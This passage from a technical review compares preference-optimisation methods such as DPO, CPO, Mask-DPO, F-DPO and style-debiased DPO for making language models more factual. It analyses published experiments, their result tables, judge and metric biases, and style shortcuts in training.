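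Results can vary widely even within one study. Zhu and colleagues repeated their training with images from a single source, COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested the models on images from another source. DPO made Qwen refuse 99.9% of unanswerable questions, but the model's accuracy on MMMU fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, whereas in the main experiment it had stayed at 50.6% after DPO. They don't explain the drop. The model may have begun refusing exam questions or become unable to answer in the expected form.

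None of the three studies varied the likelihood term while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do this simply by adding the term to DPO and SimPO at several weights, removing it from CPO, and giving every version the same starting model and a comparable learning-rate search. To measure discrimination, they would also need answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones.

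## Experiments that prefer more factual answers to less factual ones

Factuality pairs are meant to make a model's answers more accurate rather than teach it to refuse. A model can raise its FActScore just by saying less, so the number of true facts per answer also matters. The experiments below all use DPO or a modified version of it, so they give no direct evidence about CPO, SimPO or ORPO.

### Building the pairs automatically

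Most later experiments build on the method that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024). It has four steps:

1. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 288 people, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, from the pre-trained Llama 1 7B.
2. GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims. They scored every claim and averaged the scores over the answer.
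3. They compared every two answers to the same prompt and chose the one with the higher score. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 288 people gave up to 12,960 pairs.
4. They ran SFT on all of the sampled answers, good and bad, and then DPO on the pairs.

Running SFT on the rejected answers makes them likely before DPO begins, which Ren and Sutherland later found to reduce the squeezing effect. This step probably mattered most for Llama 2, which was trained on answers that Llama 1 had written.

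Tian and colleagues scored the claims in two ways. One was FActScore, which checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the other used no outside source. In the second method, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores 0.7 by maximum confidence, or 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 by expected confidence. Both scores depend on the question and not on the year in the biography, so a wrong year scores as high as the right one. Training on these scores therefore teaches a model more about which subjects to bring up than about which answers to give.

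The table shows average numbers of facts per answer, for people and medical conditions that were not in the training set.

| Model and training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 1 7B, DPO with FActScore | 14.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 1 7B, DPO with maximum confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
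| Llama 2 7B, SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO with FActScore | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO with maximum confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's own version | 21.4 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.7 |

With FActScore, the model produced fewer false facts and more true ones than SFT in every comparison. The preference pairs concerned other people and conditions, so they could not have taught the model these extra true facts. DPO must have made the model better at using what it had already learned.

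Using maximum confidence also reduced false facts, but the biographies lost 28% of their true facts with Llama 1 and 13% with Llama 2. The medical answers did not lose true facts, perhaps because the model was more confident about common conditions than about the details of people's lives.

Compared with Llama 2 Chat, the FActScore version made 56% fewer false statements in biographies and 10% fewer true ones. The abstract of *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* reports that the error rate fell by 53% for biographies and 50% for medical questions. In the results table, however, the rate for biographies fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, which is a 47% reduction and leaves it at 53% of its earlier level. The paper's 2023 version, which used smaller test sets, reported reductions of 58% and 40%.

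FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the test answers, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that FActScore rates highly. The training also affected style. GPT-4 judged the FActScore version of the model more fluent than the SFT version in 33% of comparisons, but preferred the maximum-confidence version in 75%.

### Who writes the chosen answer

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the best training examples come from a model with access to documents, as they should if more factual answers make better examples. The study trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people and evaluated it on 183. In one DPO run, the chosen and rejected biographies were both the model's own samples, selected by FActScore. In the other, the model wrote the chosen biographies with retrieved documents in its prompt and the rejected ones without them.

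| Training | Source of the chosen or target answers | FActScore | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | – | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, examples and documents in the prompt | – | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Model alone | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Model with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Model alone, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
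| DPO | Model with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

DPO on the model's own ranked biographies improved slightly on SFT, with two more true facts and one fewer false one. When DPO used document-backed biographies as the chosen answers, the model made 47% more false statements than after SFT on the same kind of biography, and slightly fewer true ones.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the chosen answers that the model did not know, which fits what Gekhman and colleagues found for SFT. The model could not learn from these pairs what the documents said about people in the test, but it could learn to write as if it had a document, with specific names and dates that it would have to invent. Before DPO, the model's test biographies contained about 35 facts with documents and 36 without, so the chosen biographies were probably not much longer than the rejected ones. After DPO, the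 test biographies contained 48 facts.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, saw the same failure with Llama 3.1 8B. When they generated the chosen answers, but not the rejected ones, with a reference document in the prompt, the share of true sentences fell from 49.2% before training to 39.4%. The model produced more than twice as many sentences, and most of the additional ones were false. False sentences in the chosen answers cannot explain the drop, because the loss function ignores them. When both answers came from another company's model, the share rose to 59.4%, compared with 77.5% when both came from the model being trained.

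In both failed experiments, the chosen answers contained more unfamiliar facts than the rejected ones, and the model had written the two sets from different prompts. Gu and colleagues suspect that the difference in prompts caused the failures. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) also recommends that the two answers come from the same distribution, so that the model can't lower its loss by exploiting differences unrelated to truth. In its experiments on factual questions, DPO improved the model more than SFT did, even with less training data.

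The evidence about unfamiliar facts is cleaner for SFT. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied the share of known claims in the target responses for Qwen 3 4B while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. They counted a claim as known if the base model could recall it in answer to several differently worded questions.

| Known claims among the factual claims in the targets | Refusals, out of 500 biographies | True claims in all biographies | Share of claims that were true |
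|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training on targets in which half the claims were unknown lowered precision as much as training on targets with only unknown claims. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model refused often only when the other targets contained no unknown claims. Precision rose with those targets partly because the model made fewer claims, including 37% fewer true ones than with the half-known targets.

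SFT targets that the model writes itself can still be unfamiliar or false. Becker and colleagues also tested the SFT stage of FLAME, which replaces human answers to factual questions with the base model's own. In the resulting biographies, 34.0% of the claims were true, compared with 36.0% after SFT on human answers. The model's own samples contain false claims too, and SFT trains it to repeat them. Ranking the samples and rejecting the worst, as in FLAME's DPO stage, gives the model at least some information about which of its claims are false.

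*PretrainRL* (2026) uses DPO with the correct answer as chosen and a sampled wrong answer as rejected, whether or not the model knows the fact. This looks like the method that failed in FLAME, but *PretrainRL* uses it during pre-training, where the aim is to make true facts more probable. The same kind of preference pair might therefore help a model that is still learning facts but harm one that is learning how to respond.

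### True sentences in rejected answers

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. Suppose a chosen biography has four true sentences and one false one, while the rejected biography has two true and three false. DPO makes the false sentence in the chosen biography more likely and the two true sentences in the rejected one less likely.

Mask-DPO leaves these three sentences out of the loss. For a sentence *s*, let d(s) be the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, given the prompt and the preceding sentences. Ordinary DPO adds up d(s) over every sentence in each answer. The masked version is

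loss = −log σ(β[sum of d(s) over true sentences in c − sum of d(s) over false sentences in r]).

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinated sentences, labelled the training answers. Both ANAH-v2 and FActScore graded the test answers. In the table, the ANAH-v2 counts appear to be totals for the test, while the FActScore counts are averages per answer.

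| Training | True sentences, ANAH-v2 | False sentences, ANAH-v2 | Share true | True facts, FActScore | False facts, FActScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 5.95 | 21.3 | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same pairs | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 5.71 | 19.0 | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 5.90 | 18.6 | 25.6% |

According to the annotator ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO removed two thirds of the false sentences and added true ones. FActScore shows a much smaller effect, with 13% fewer false facts and no increase in true ones. Masking improved on ordinary DPO by 9 points on ANAH-v2 and 2 points on FActScore. FActScore may suit these questions poorly, since it rated only about a fifth of the original model's facts as supported. But ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, so its larger gains probably overstate the improvement.

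Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4% on biographies, which were not part of the training. The model's biographies contained fewer facts overall, with false ones falling from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography and true ones from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues also trained the same model with the FActScore version of Tian's method. It reached 38.0% with 15.9 true facts per biography, so Mask-DPO scored 1.4 points higher but produced almost a quarter fewer true facts.

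### Rejecting a true but unfamiliar answer

If unfamiliar facts do harm in chosen answers, they might be useful in rejected ones even when they are true, though using them this way would make some true statements less likely.

No published factuality experiment seems to test this by comparing pairs that reject a true, unfamiliar answer with similar pairs that reject a false one. The maximum-confidence scores of Tian and colleagues come closest, because they penalise uncertain subjects whether or not the answer is right. The loss of true facts in biographies is consistent with the expected harm. So are the Mask-DPO results, in which ordinary DPO slightly reduced the number of true sentences and the masked loss raised it. But the mask also stops the model from learning false sentences in the chosen answers, and Gu and colleagues did not test the two parts of the mask separately.

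The closest test for refusal pairs is the Divide-Then-Align run that used only correct answers to unanswerable questions as rejected samples, but it did not measure whether the model lost facts.

In a related case, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) updates a model's knowledge through continued pre-training followed by preference optimisation. The model generates the rejected answers itself, and most are correct because it already knows part of the material. Its authors know of no earlier work that explicitly addressed this setting. These correct answers are at least partly familiar to the model, so rejecting them differs from rejecting lucky guesses.

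### Why training on some topics helps with others

Gu and colleagues also examined why Mask-DPO improved answers about topics that were not in the training data. They first reduced either the number of topics in the training set or the number of questions per topic.

| Share of the training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
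| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better. A follow-up experiment divided the training topics into a group close to the test topics and a group far from them. When closeness was measured with Llama's own internal representations, training on the near group gave 73.4% true sentences and training on the far group gave 68.9%. With representations from two other models, the difference was less than a percentage point, about the same as between two random groups. InternLM2 7B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

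Their explanation is that a model confuses related topics, for example by attributing one person's work to another. Training it to keep one topic separate would then also help with topics it represents similarly. This matches Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which how much a training step on one question affects another depends on how similarly the model processes them.

Gu and colleagues claim that the training changed the model's internal knowledge, not only how likely it was to give certain answers. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the most factual one. With 256 samples, the original model reached 81.0% true sentences and the trained one 94.1%. That gap of 13.1 points was down from 22.9 with a single sample, so more sampling recovered much of the difference. The same annotator picked the best answers and graded them, and a short answer can reach 100% more easily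 than a long one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model's knowledge changed.

### Adding factuality to general preference data

Developers rarely train a model for factuality alone. Their main preference data favour helpful answers, which are often longer, and training on them can make the model less factual. Lin and colleagues measured this conflict on Llama 2 70B. They built the general pairs from the model's own ratings of how well its answers followed instructions. For the factuality pairs, they took four answers to each factual instruction and paired the one with the highest share of correct facts with the one with the lowest. They discarded a pair if the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. In the table, "Factual SFT" means the model itself wrote the SFT targets for factual instructions.

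| Starting model and preference pairs | Biographies, true / false | Factual AlpacaEval instructions, true / false | FAVA, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, no pairs | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, general pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, factuality pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 |
| Ordinary SFT, both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 |
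| Factual SFT, general pairs | 24.0 / 28.7 | 21.6 / 28.8 | 25.4 / 22.0 |
| Factual SFT, both | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

AlpacaEval contains general instructions, and FAVA contains instructions that require knowledge. Training on general pairs alone increased the number of both true and false facts. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced the number of false facts and changed the number of true ones by at most 1.3, but on AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model trained on general pairs in only 40.8% of comparisons.

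The last two rows give the best evidence that factuality pairs can do more than shorten answers. Adding factuality pairs to the general pairs increased the number of true facts on all three tests, while the number of false facts fell on one and barely changed on the others. But the base model with five example biographies in its prompt had a higher FActScore, 53.1%, than any of the trained models. It wrote shorter biographies, with 15.3 true facts and 13.5 false ones.

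Another approach is to correct the general preference data itself. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose F-DPO. It starts from labels that mark each response as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then adds a margin to the loss:

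loss = −log σ(β(G − G₀ − λΔh)).

Here Δh is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 if both responses have the same label. The main experiments use a λ of 100. With a β of 0.1, for example, the weight on a pair with Δh = 1 would start at almost 1 instead of 0.5 and fall to 0.5 only after the gap had grown by 100. The margin therefore keeps DPO from stopping early on these pairs.

The training set had 45,000 pairs, based on about 80,000 general preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels. To get more hallucinated responses, the researchers had a language model insert errors into correct answers. They trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 10. They counted any answer that scored below 5 as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates on held-out questions from the same data and on AlpacaEval.

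| Model | Held-out, before training | Held-out, DPO | Held-out, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before training | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
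| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate on held-out questions for five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it for every model except Gemma 2 2B. Both parts of the method helped. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 29.0% with DPO, 26.0% with swapping alone, 23.4% with the margin alone and 15.4% with both.

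These gains depend heavily on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training data and graded every result in the table. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they did not measure only factuality. When the DPO model complied with a request to help break an agency's encryption, the judge scored its answer 1 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect safer behaviour.

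The gains almost disappeared on AlpacaEval, partly because most models had few hallucinations there before training. Qwen 3 8B, which improved the most on the held-out questions, hallucinated more on AlpacaEval after training. Before training, the judge had rated 49% of this model's held-out answers as unhelpful, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval, so part of its improvement on the held-out questions may have come from more complete answers.

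Accuracy on a multiple-choice test from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions and does not depend on the judge, rose from 50.0% to 58.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report the number of true facts per answer, but the helpfulness scores rose on the held-out questions and changed little on AlpacaEval. This suggests that the answers did not become much less informative, although these scores come from the same judge.

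### Reruns by another group

In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested Tian's method as a baseline on three newer models. They first ran SFT on questions and answers from Wikipedia, about 40% of which they classed as unfamiliar. The DPO pairs contrasted a correct sample with a wrong one for short questions, and the samples with the highest and lowest FActScores for long answers.

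In the table, PopQA is a set of questions about obscure subjects, and LongFact is a set of prompts for long answers about specific objects or subjects. LongFact recall compares the number of true facts with a target of 48, and F1 combines recall with precision.

| Model and training | TriviaQA | PopQA | True facts per biography | Biography FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact F1 |
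|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 64.09 | 32.30 | 13.87 | 24.95 | 68.79 | 63.25 | 64.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, then DPO | 63.93 | 34.20 | 14.16 | 26.18 | 65.80 | 57.93 | 60.50 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 58.79 | 26.40 | 9.89 | 18.13 | 57.73 | 51.35 | 53.57 |
| Mistral 7B, then DPO | 59.41 | 26.64 | 10.28 | 19.33 | 60.08 | 51.41 | 54.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, SFT | 68.09 | 33.09 | 15.92 | 28.08 | 64.45 | 57.37 | 59.53 |
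| Mistral Nemo 12B, then DPO | 68.24 | 33.25 | 15.21 | 27.17 | 73.22 | 61.92 | 63.99 |

DPO hardly changed accuracy on short questions, apart from a gain of 1.9 points for Llama on PopQA. In long answers, Llama lost both precision and true facts on LongFact but improved slightly on biographies, while Mistral Nemo did the opposite. With only 114 LongFact questions and 138 to 183 biographies, some of these changes may be noise. Precision and the number of true facts usually moved together, so there is little sign that the models became more precise by saying less.

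These results are much weaker than those of Tian and colleagues, and the training set-up may explain why. Tian and colleagues used the same sampled answers for SFT and for the DPO pairs. Huang and colleagues ran SFT on text from Wikipedia but sampled the answers for the pairs from the model before SFT, so the rejected answers were no longer typical of the model that DPO was training. The training was also short, with at most about 125 DPO updates, because there was one pair for each of 2,000 long questions and DPO made two passes over the data in batches of 32.

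Gu and colleagues reran the same method and got a better result, with 24% fewer false facts in biographies and 5% fewer true ones. The two reruns suggest that the method can work on newer models, but that its success depends on the details of training.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, SFT did more damage than DPO repaired. Before SFT, the pre-trained Llama 3 8B, prompted with examples, scored 67.03% on TriviaQA and 33.05% on biographies, with 29.26 true facts per biography. SFT cut the number of true facts by more than half, although the answers may also have become shorter because the Wikipedia targets were only about 200 words long.

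### An alternative without rejected answers

Huang and colleagues' own method, SEAL, changes SFT instead of adding a preference stage. It introduces a special token that stands for rejecting the next word of the target. Whenever the model's most likely token differs from the target, SEAL moves part of the training signal to the special token:

α = 0.5 · (1 − p(target)/p(most likely token)).

If the target token has a probability of 0.1 and the model's most likely token has 0.4, α is 0.375. The training target is then a probability of 0.625 for the target token and 0.375 for the special token. Unfamiliar facts therefore influence the model less, and it learns to flag them with the special token. A further penalty discourages the special token where the model already predicts the target correctly.

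When answering a question, the trained model compares several possible continuations and penalises those where the special token's probability is high. It never outputs the token itself. For Llama 3 8B, SEAL raised accuracy over SFT from 64.09% to 66.52% on TriviaQA and from 32.30% to 38.95% on PopQA. The FActScore for biographies rose from 24.95% to 29.75%. The model did not achieve this by saying less, since the number of true facts also rose, from 13.87 to 17.68.

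The comparison with DPO favours SEAL somewhat, because the other methods used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. With greedy decoding, SEAL scored 65.61% on TriviaQA and 27.40% on biographies, which are smaller gains than full SEAL's but still larger than DPO's in the same study. Even full SEAL remained below the pre-trained model on both tests, so it mainly limited the damage from SFT.

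## Tests outside the training domain

Real users ask many kinds of questions that a preference dataset leaves out, so a useful method should reduce hallucination on those too. The experiments so far included a few such tests, with mixed results. DPO beat SFT on TriviaQA but lost to it on Natural Questions. CPO and ORPO still beat SFT when models trained on Visual-Idk were tested on science questions, and Mask-DPO improved biographies although its training data contained none. A broader test, which also includes CPO, shows that training on factuality pairs can improve one kind of answer and make another much worse.

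### Training on biographies alone

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024; not the group that proposed HyPO) trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on biographies of famous people. Each model wrote several biographies per person, and in each pair the one with the higher FActScore became the chosen response. This gave 2,730 pairs for Llama 2 and 2,777 for Llama 3.

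They trained each model for three passes with DPO, CPO and three other objectives. In the notation used for DPO earlier, two of these are

IPO: loss = (G − G₀ − 1/(2τ))²

RSO: loss = max(0, 1 − γ(G − G₀)),

where τ and γ are constants. IPO aims for a fixed gap and pushes back if training overshoots it. RSO, in the simplified form used here, ignores a pair once its gap is large enough. The last objective, KTO, scores each response separately as desirable or undesirable.

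The tests covered 44 biographies, 100 open-ended prompts from FAVA, 986 questions with a false premise and 946 short questions about particular people and things. One false-premise question is why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics; he won the 1921 prize. A typical short question is which languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The first two columns of results are FActScores, and the last two are percentages of correct answers.

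| Model and training | Biographies | Open topics | False premises | Entity questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 86.37 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 |
| DPO | 91.94 | 72.32 | 56.01 | 70.21 |
| IPO | 82.81 | 68.11 | 85.76 | 56.15 |
| KTO | 86.17 | 69.24 | 65.93 | 73.95 |
| CPO | 91.25 | 71.43 | 59.92 | 67.21 |
| RSO | 89.82 | 70.93 | 47.26 | 70.84 |
| Llama 2 7B, before training | 82.11 | 60.37 | 22.99 | 68.09 |
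| DPO | 87.35 | 62.37 | 36.18 | 65.11 |
| IPO | 85.66 | 64.30 | 37.03 | 64.67 |
| KTO | 82.88 | 61.25 | 43.99 | 60.92 |
| CPO | 89.15 | 62.31 | 34.49 | 67.44 |
| RSO | 87.63 | 62.18 | 35.76 | 65.08 |

CPO made Llama 3's biographies more accurate without shortening them. True facts per biography rose from 33.9 to 36.2, and false ones fell from 5.4 to 3.5. But the same training lowered accuracy on false-premise questions by 23 points and on entity questions by 7. CPO's likelihood term did not prevent these losses, and DPO and RSO produced a similar pattern. IPO was the only objective that did not lower Llama 3's accuracy on false-premise questions, but it lowered accuracy on entity questions by 18 points and made the biographies worse.

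The paper's introduction gives the maximum drop as 8.47%, which matches RSO's fall in the average over all four tests, including the biographies. On false premises alone, RSO fell by almost 36 points.

Llama 2 improved by 11 to 21 points on false-premise questions and became slightly to moderately worse at entity questions. Yuan and colleagues don't explain why the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. Llama 2 started at only 23%, so its score had much less room to fall. Each model also trained on its own biographies, and the more accurate biographies may have differed from the less accurate ones in other ways that varied between the two models.

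### Too little change, or unwanted change?

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor results. One was under-alignment, in which training barely changes how the model answers other kinds of question. The other was over-alignment, in which the model learns something unrelated to factuality, such as a habit of writing vaguely, and applies it to other questions.

To decide between them, they fed each response from a trained model, token by token, to the original model. They called a token "shifted" if the original model ranked it lower than the trained one did. Shifted tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in answers on open topics, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

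This is reasonable for the test they examined, but the measurement covers only Llama 2 on biographies and open topics. Llama 2's scores on open topics had risen slightly under every objective. The measurement explains why those gains were small, but it does little to explain the large losses on Llama 3.

Under-alignment cannot explain those losses, because a model that answers as it did before gets about the same score. CPO lowered Llama 3's accuracy on false premises by 23 points, so at least about 227 of the 986 answers must have changed from right to wrong. This could happen even if few tokens shifted, because a few words near the start of an answer can determine whether the model challenges or accepts the premise.

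Their experiment on the amount of data also suggests that training changed the model in unwanted ways. When they trained Llama 2 on more biography pairs, accuracy on entity questions fell sharply, while scores on biographies and open topics soon stopped improving. More pairs should have helped if the problem had been too little training.

A larger difference in factuality between the two answers did not reliably help either. Yuan and colleagues sorted the pairs into three equal-sized groups, with FActScore gaps of up to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and more than 0.2. With DPO on Llama 2, the middle group gave the best results outside biographies. They suggest that FActScore measures agreement with an outside source, which may have little to do with the facts the model has learned. Another possibility is that two biographies with very different scores also tend to differ more in length, detail or tone,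 so the model learns from those differences as well as from accuracy.

### Pairs about single facts

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues added preference pairs about one fact at a time, in a method they call APEFT:

1. ChatGPT split the chosen and rejected biographies into short statements of one fact each.
2. The model judged several times whether each statement was true or false.
3. Yuan and colleagues kept the statements that the model judged correctly in some samples but not all, since these were facts it half knew.
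4. For each of these, a correct verdict became the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected response.

They mixed 2,063 such pairs with each model's biography pairs. The table shows the change in points compared with training on the biography pairs alone.

| Model and objective | Biographies | Open topics | False premises | Entity questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | −1.3 | −2.8 | +11.3 | +7.1 |
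| Llama 3, IPO | +1.9 | −2.8 | +10.2 | +16.4 |
| Llama 3, KTO | −1.3 | −4.5 | +30.9 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3, CPO | −1.0 | −1.9 | +32.5 | +8.2 |
| Llama 3, RSO | −1.7 | −1.5 | +23.9 | +9.4 |
| Llama 2, DPO | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +4.5 |
| Llama 2, IPO | +2.5 | +1.5 | −6.5 | +7.9 |
| Llama 2, KTO | +1.7 | +2.7 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2, CPO | +0.4 | +3.6 | −3.9 | +3.4 |
| Llama 2, RSO | +1.4 | +2.9 | +3.4 | +2.5 |

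With CPO, Llama 3's accuracy on false premises rose from 59.9% to 92.4%, above the 82.9% it scored before any training. With DPO and RSO, it recovered only to 67.3% and 71.2%. Llama 3's scores on open topics fell under every objective. Llama 2 was less accurate on false premises with the extra pairs than without them under three of the five objectives.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 3.45%, but the gains in the results table average 4.1 points. Llama 3 gained 6.8 points on average and Llama 2 only 1.4. Small differences in this table may be unreliable, because two sets of figures appear twice under different runs, which suggests copying errors.

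A control experiment helps explain the gains. Yuan and colleagues replaced the single-fact pairs with pairs made from TriviaQA questions about the same famous people, again using questions that the model half knew. In all ten combinations of model and objective, the trivia pairs raised accuracy on entity questions and lowered it on false premises. Llama 3 with RSO, for example, rose from 70.8% to 80.2% on entity questions and fell from 47.3% to 37.5% on false premises.

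Each kind of pair seems to have helped most on the test it resembled. The trivia pairs are short questions about people, much like the entity questions, and training on them always rewards the model for answering. The single-fact pairs are questions about whether a statement is true. Some of the statements are false, so these pairs train the model to reject false claims, and the false-premise test is no longer fully outside the training domain. The remedy is therefore stronger evidence that varied training data helps than that a general sense of factuality transfers between kinds of question.

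Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train only on short answers in *Self-Memory Alignment*, a later version of the paper that recommended drawing both answers from the same distribution. They sample several answers to each question from the model and use DPO to train it to prefer a correct one to a wrong one. Their 181,000 Chinese questions come from popular encyclopedia entries in 21 fields, so the model has probably seen most of the facts. They report that methods using open-ended questions made models worse on other factuality tests, whereas their own method improved Qwen and Baichuan models on all seven benchmarks, including tests of helpfulness and general skills.

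The poor transfer of earlier methods has been attributed partly to FActScore, which reflects length as well as accuracy, and partly to mistakes in checking single facts, for instance when two people share a name. Short answers with a known reference avoid both problems and leave less room for the chosen and rejected answers to differ in style.

### Learning the style of the chosen answers

Preference training cannot separate facts from style. If the chosen answers are usually shorter, more formal or laid out in a certain way, the model can lower its loss by copying that feature.

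Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed this for a simplified model in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. Early in training, DPO changes the weight on each feature in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. If a style feature is uncorrelated with quality, its weight settles, to a first approximation, at

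(2/β) × (average difference) / (average squared difference).

The number of training pairs does not appear in this formula, so collecting more of the same data does not remove the shortcut. A style feature whose average difference is zero can also gain weight if it varies with a feature that matters. The shortcut does harm when the link between style and quality changes after training, as it can on a new kind of question. This might explain why more biography pairs made Llama 2 worse on entity questions, though Yuan and colleagues did not measure style.

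Moya and colleagues reduce the model's reliance on style by adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style and randomly labelling one as preferred. These ties leave what the model learns about quality intact. In *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), the researchers achieved a similar reduction with fewer ties by choosing those with the largest predicted effect.

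*Style-Debiased DPO* measures the problem in models that had just learned new material through continued pre-training. The researchers used reference answers as the preferred responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In one pair, about a story character's reaction to the Chrysler Building, both responses gave the same correct option. The reference answer had 76 words and the model's had 116, so DPO would have penalised a correct answer for its style.

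GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each rejected answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 1. If the answer scored at least 0.5, the pair counted as differing only in style. Such pairs made up about two thirds of the pairs for QuALITY, a test about long stories, and 85% of those for AToKE, a test about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. The model needed the source text to catch subtle errors. On QuALITY's multiple-choice pairs, it classed about 33% of the rejected answers as wrong when it was given the article, but only about 11% without it.

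The correction reverses the preference in the style-only pairs and gives them a weight of p/(1 − p), where *p* is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. If 33 of 100 pairs have such a difference, each of the other 67 gets a weight of about 0.49. The 33 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style, and the 67 reversed pairs push it back by the same total amount. The two effects cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is about the same in every pair. An extra penalty keeps the correct rejected answers from becoming less likely than under the reference model.

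On AToKE, ordinary DPO made the models lose some of what they had learned, while the corrected version helped them learn more. The last three columns show the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Before preference training | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.8% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
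| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.6% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

DPO did little harm to Gemma, whose rejected answers were mostly wrong, but badly harmed the two models whose rejected answers were mostly right. This is good evidence that rejecting correct answers damages a model's recall of facts, although each result comes from a single training run. The corrected Llama model's answers also grew from an average of 6 words to 272, often because it repeated the same sentence. The judge accepted long answers if they contained the right fact and no contradiction. Gemma improved just as clearly with answers of about 10 words, so length does not explain the gains.

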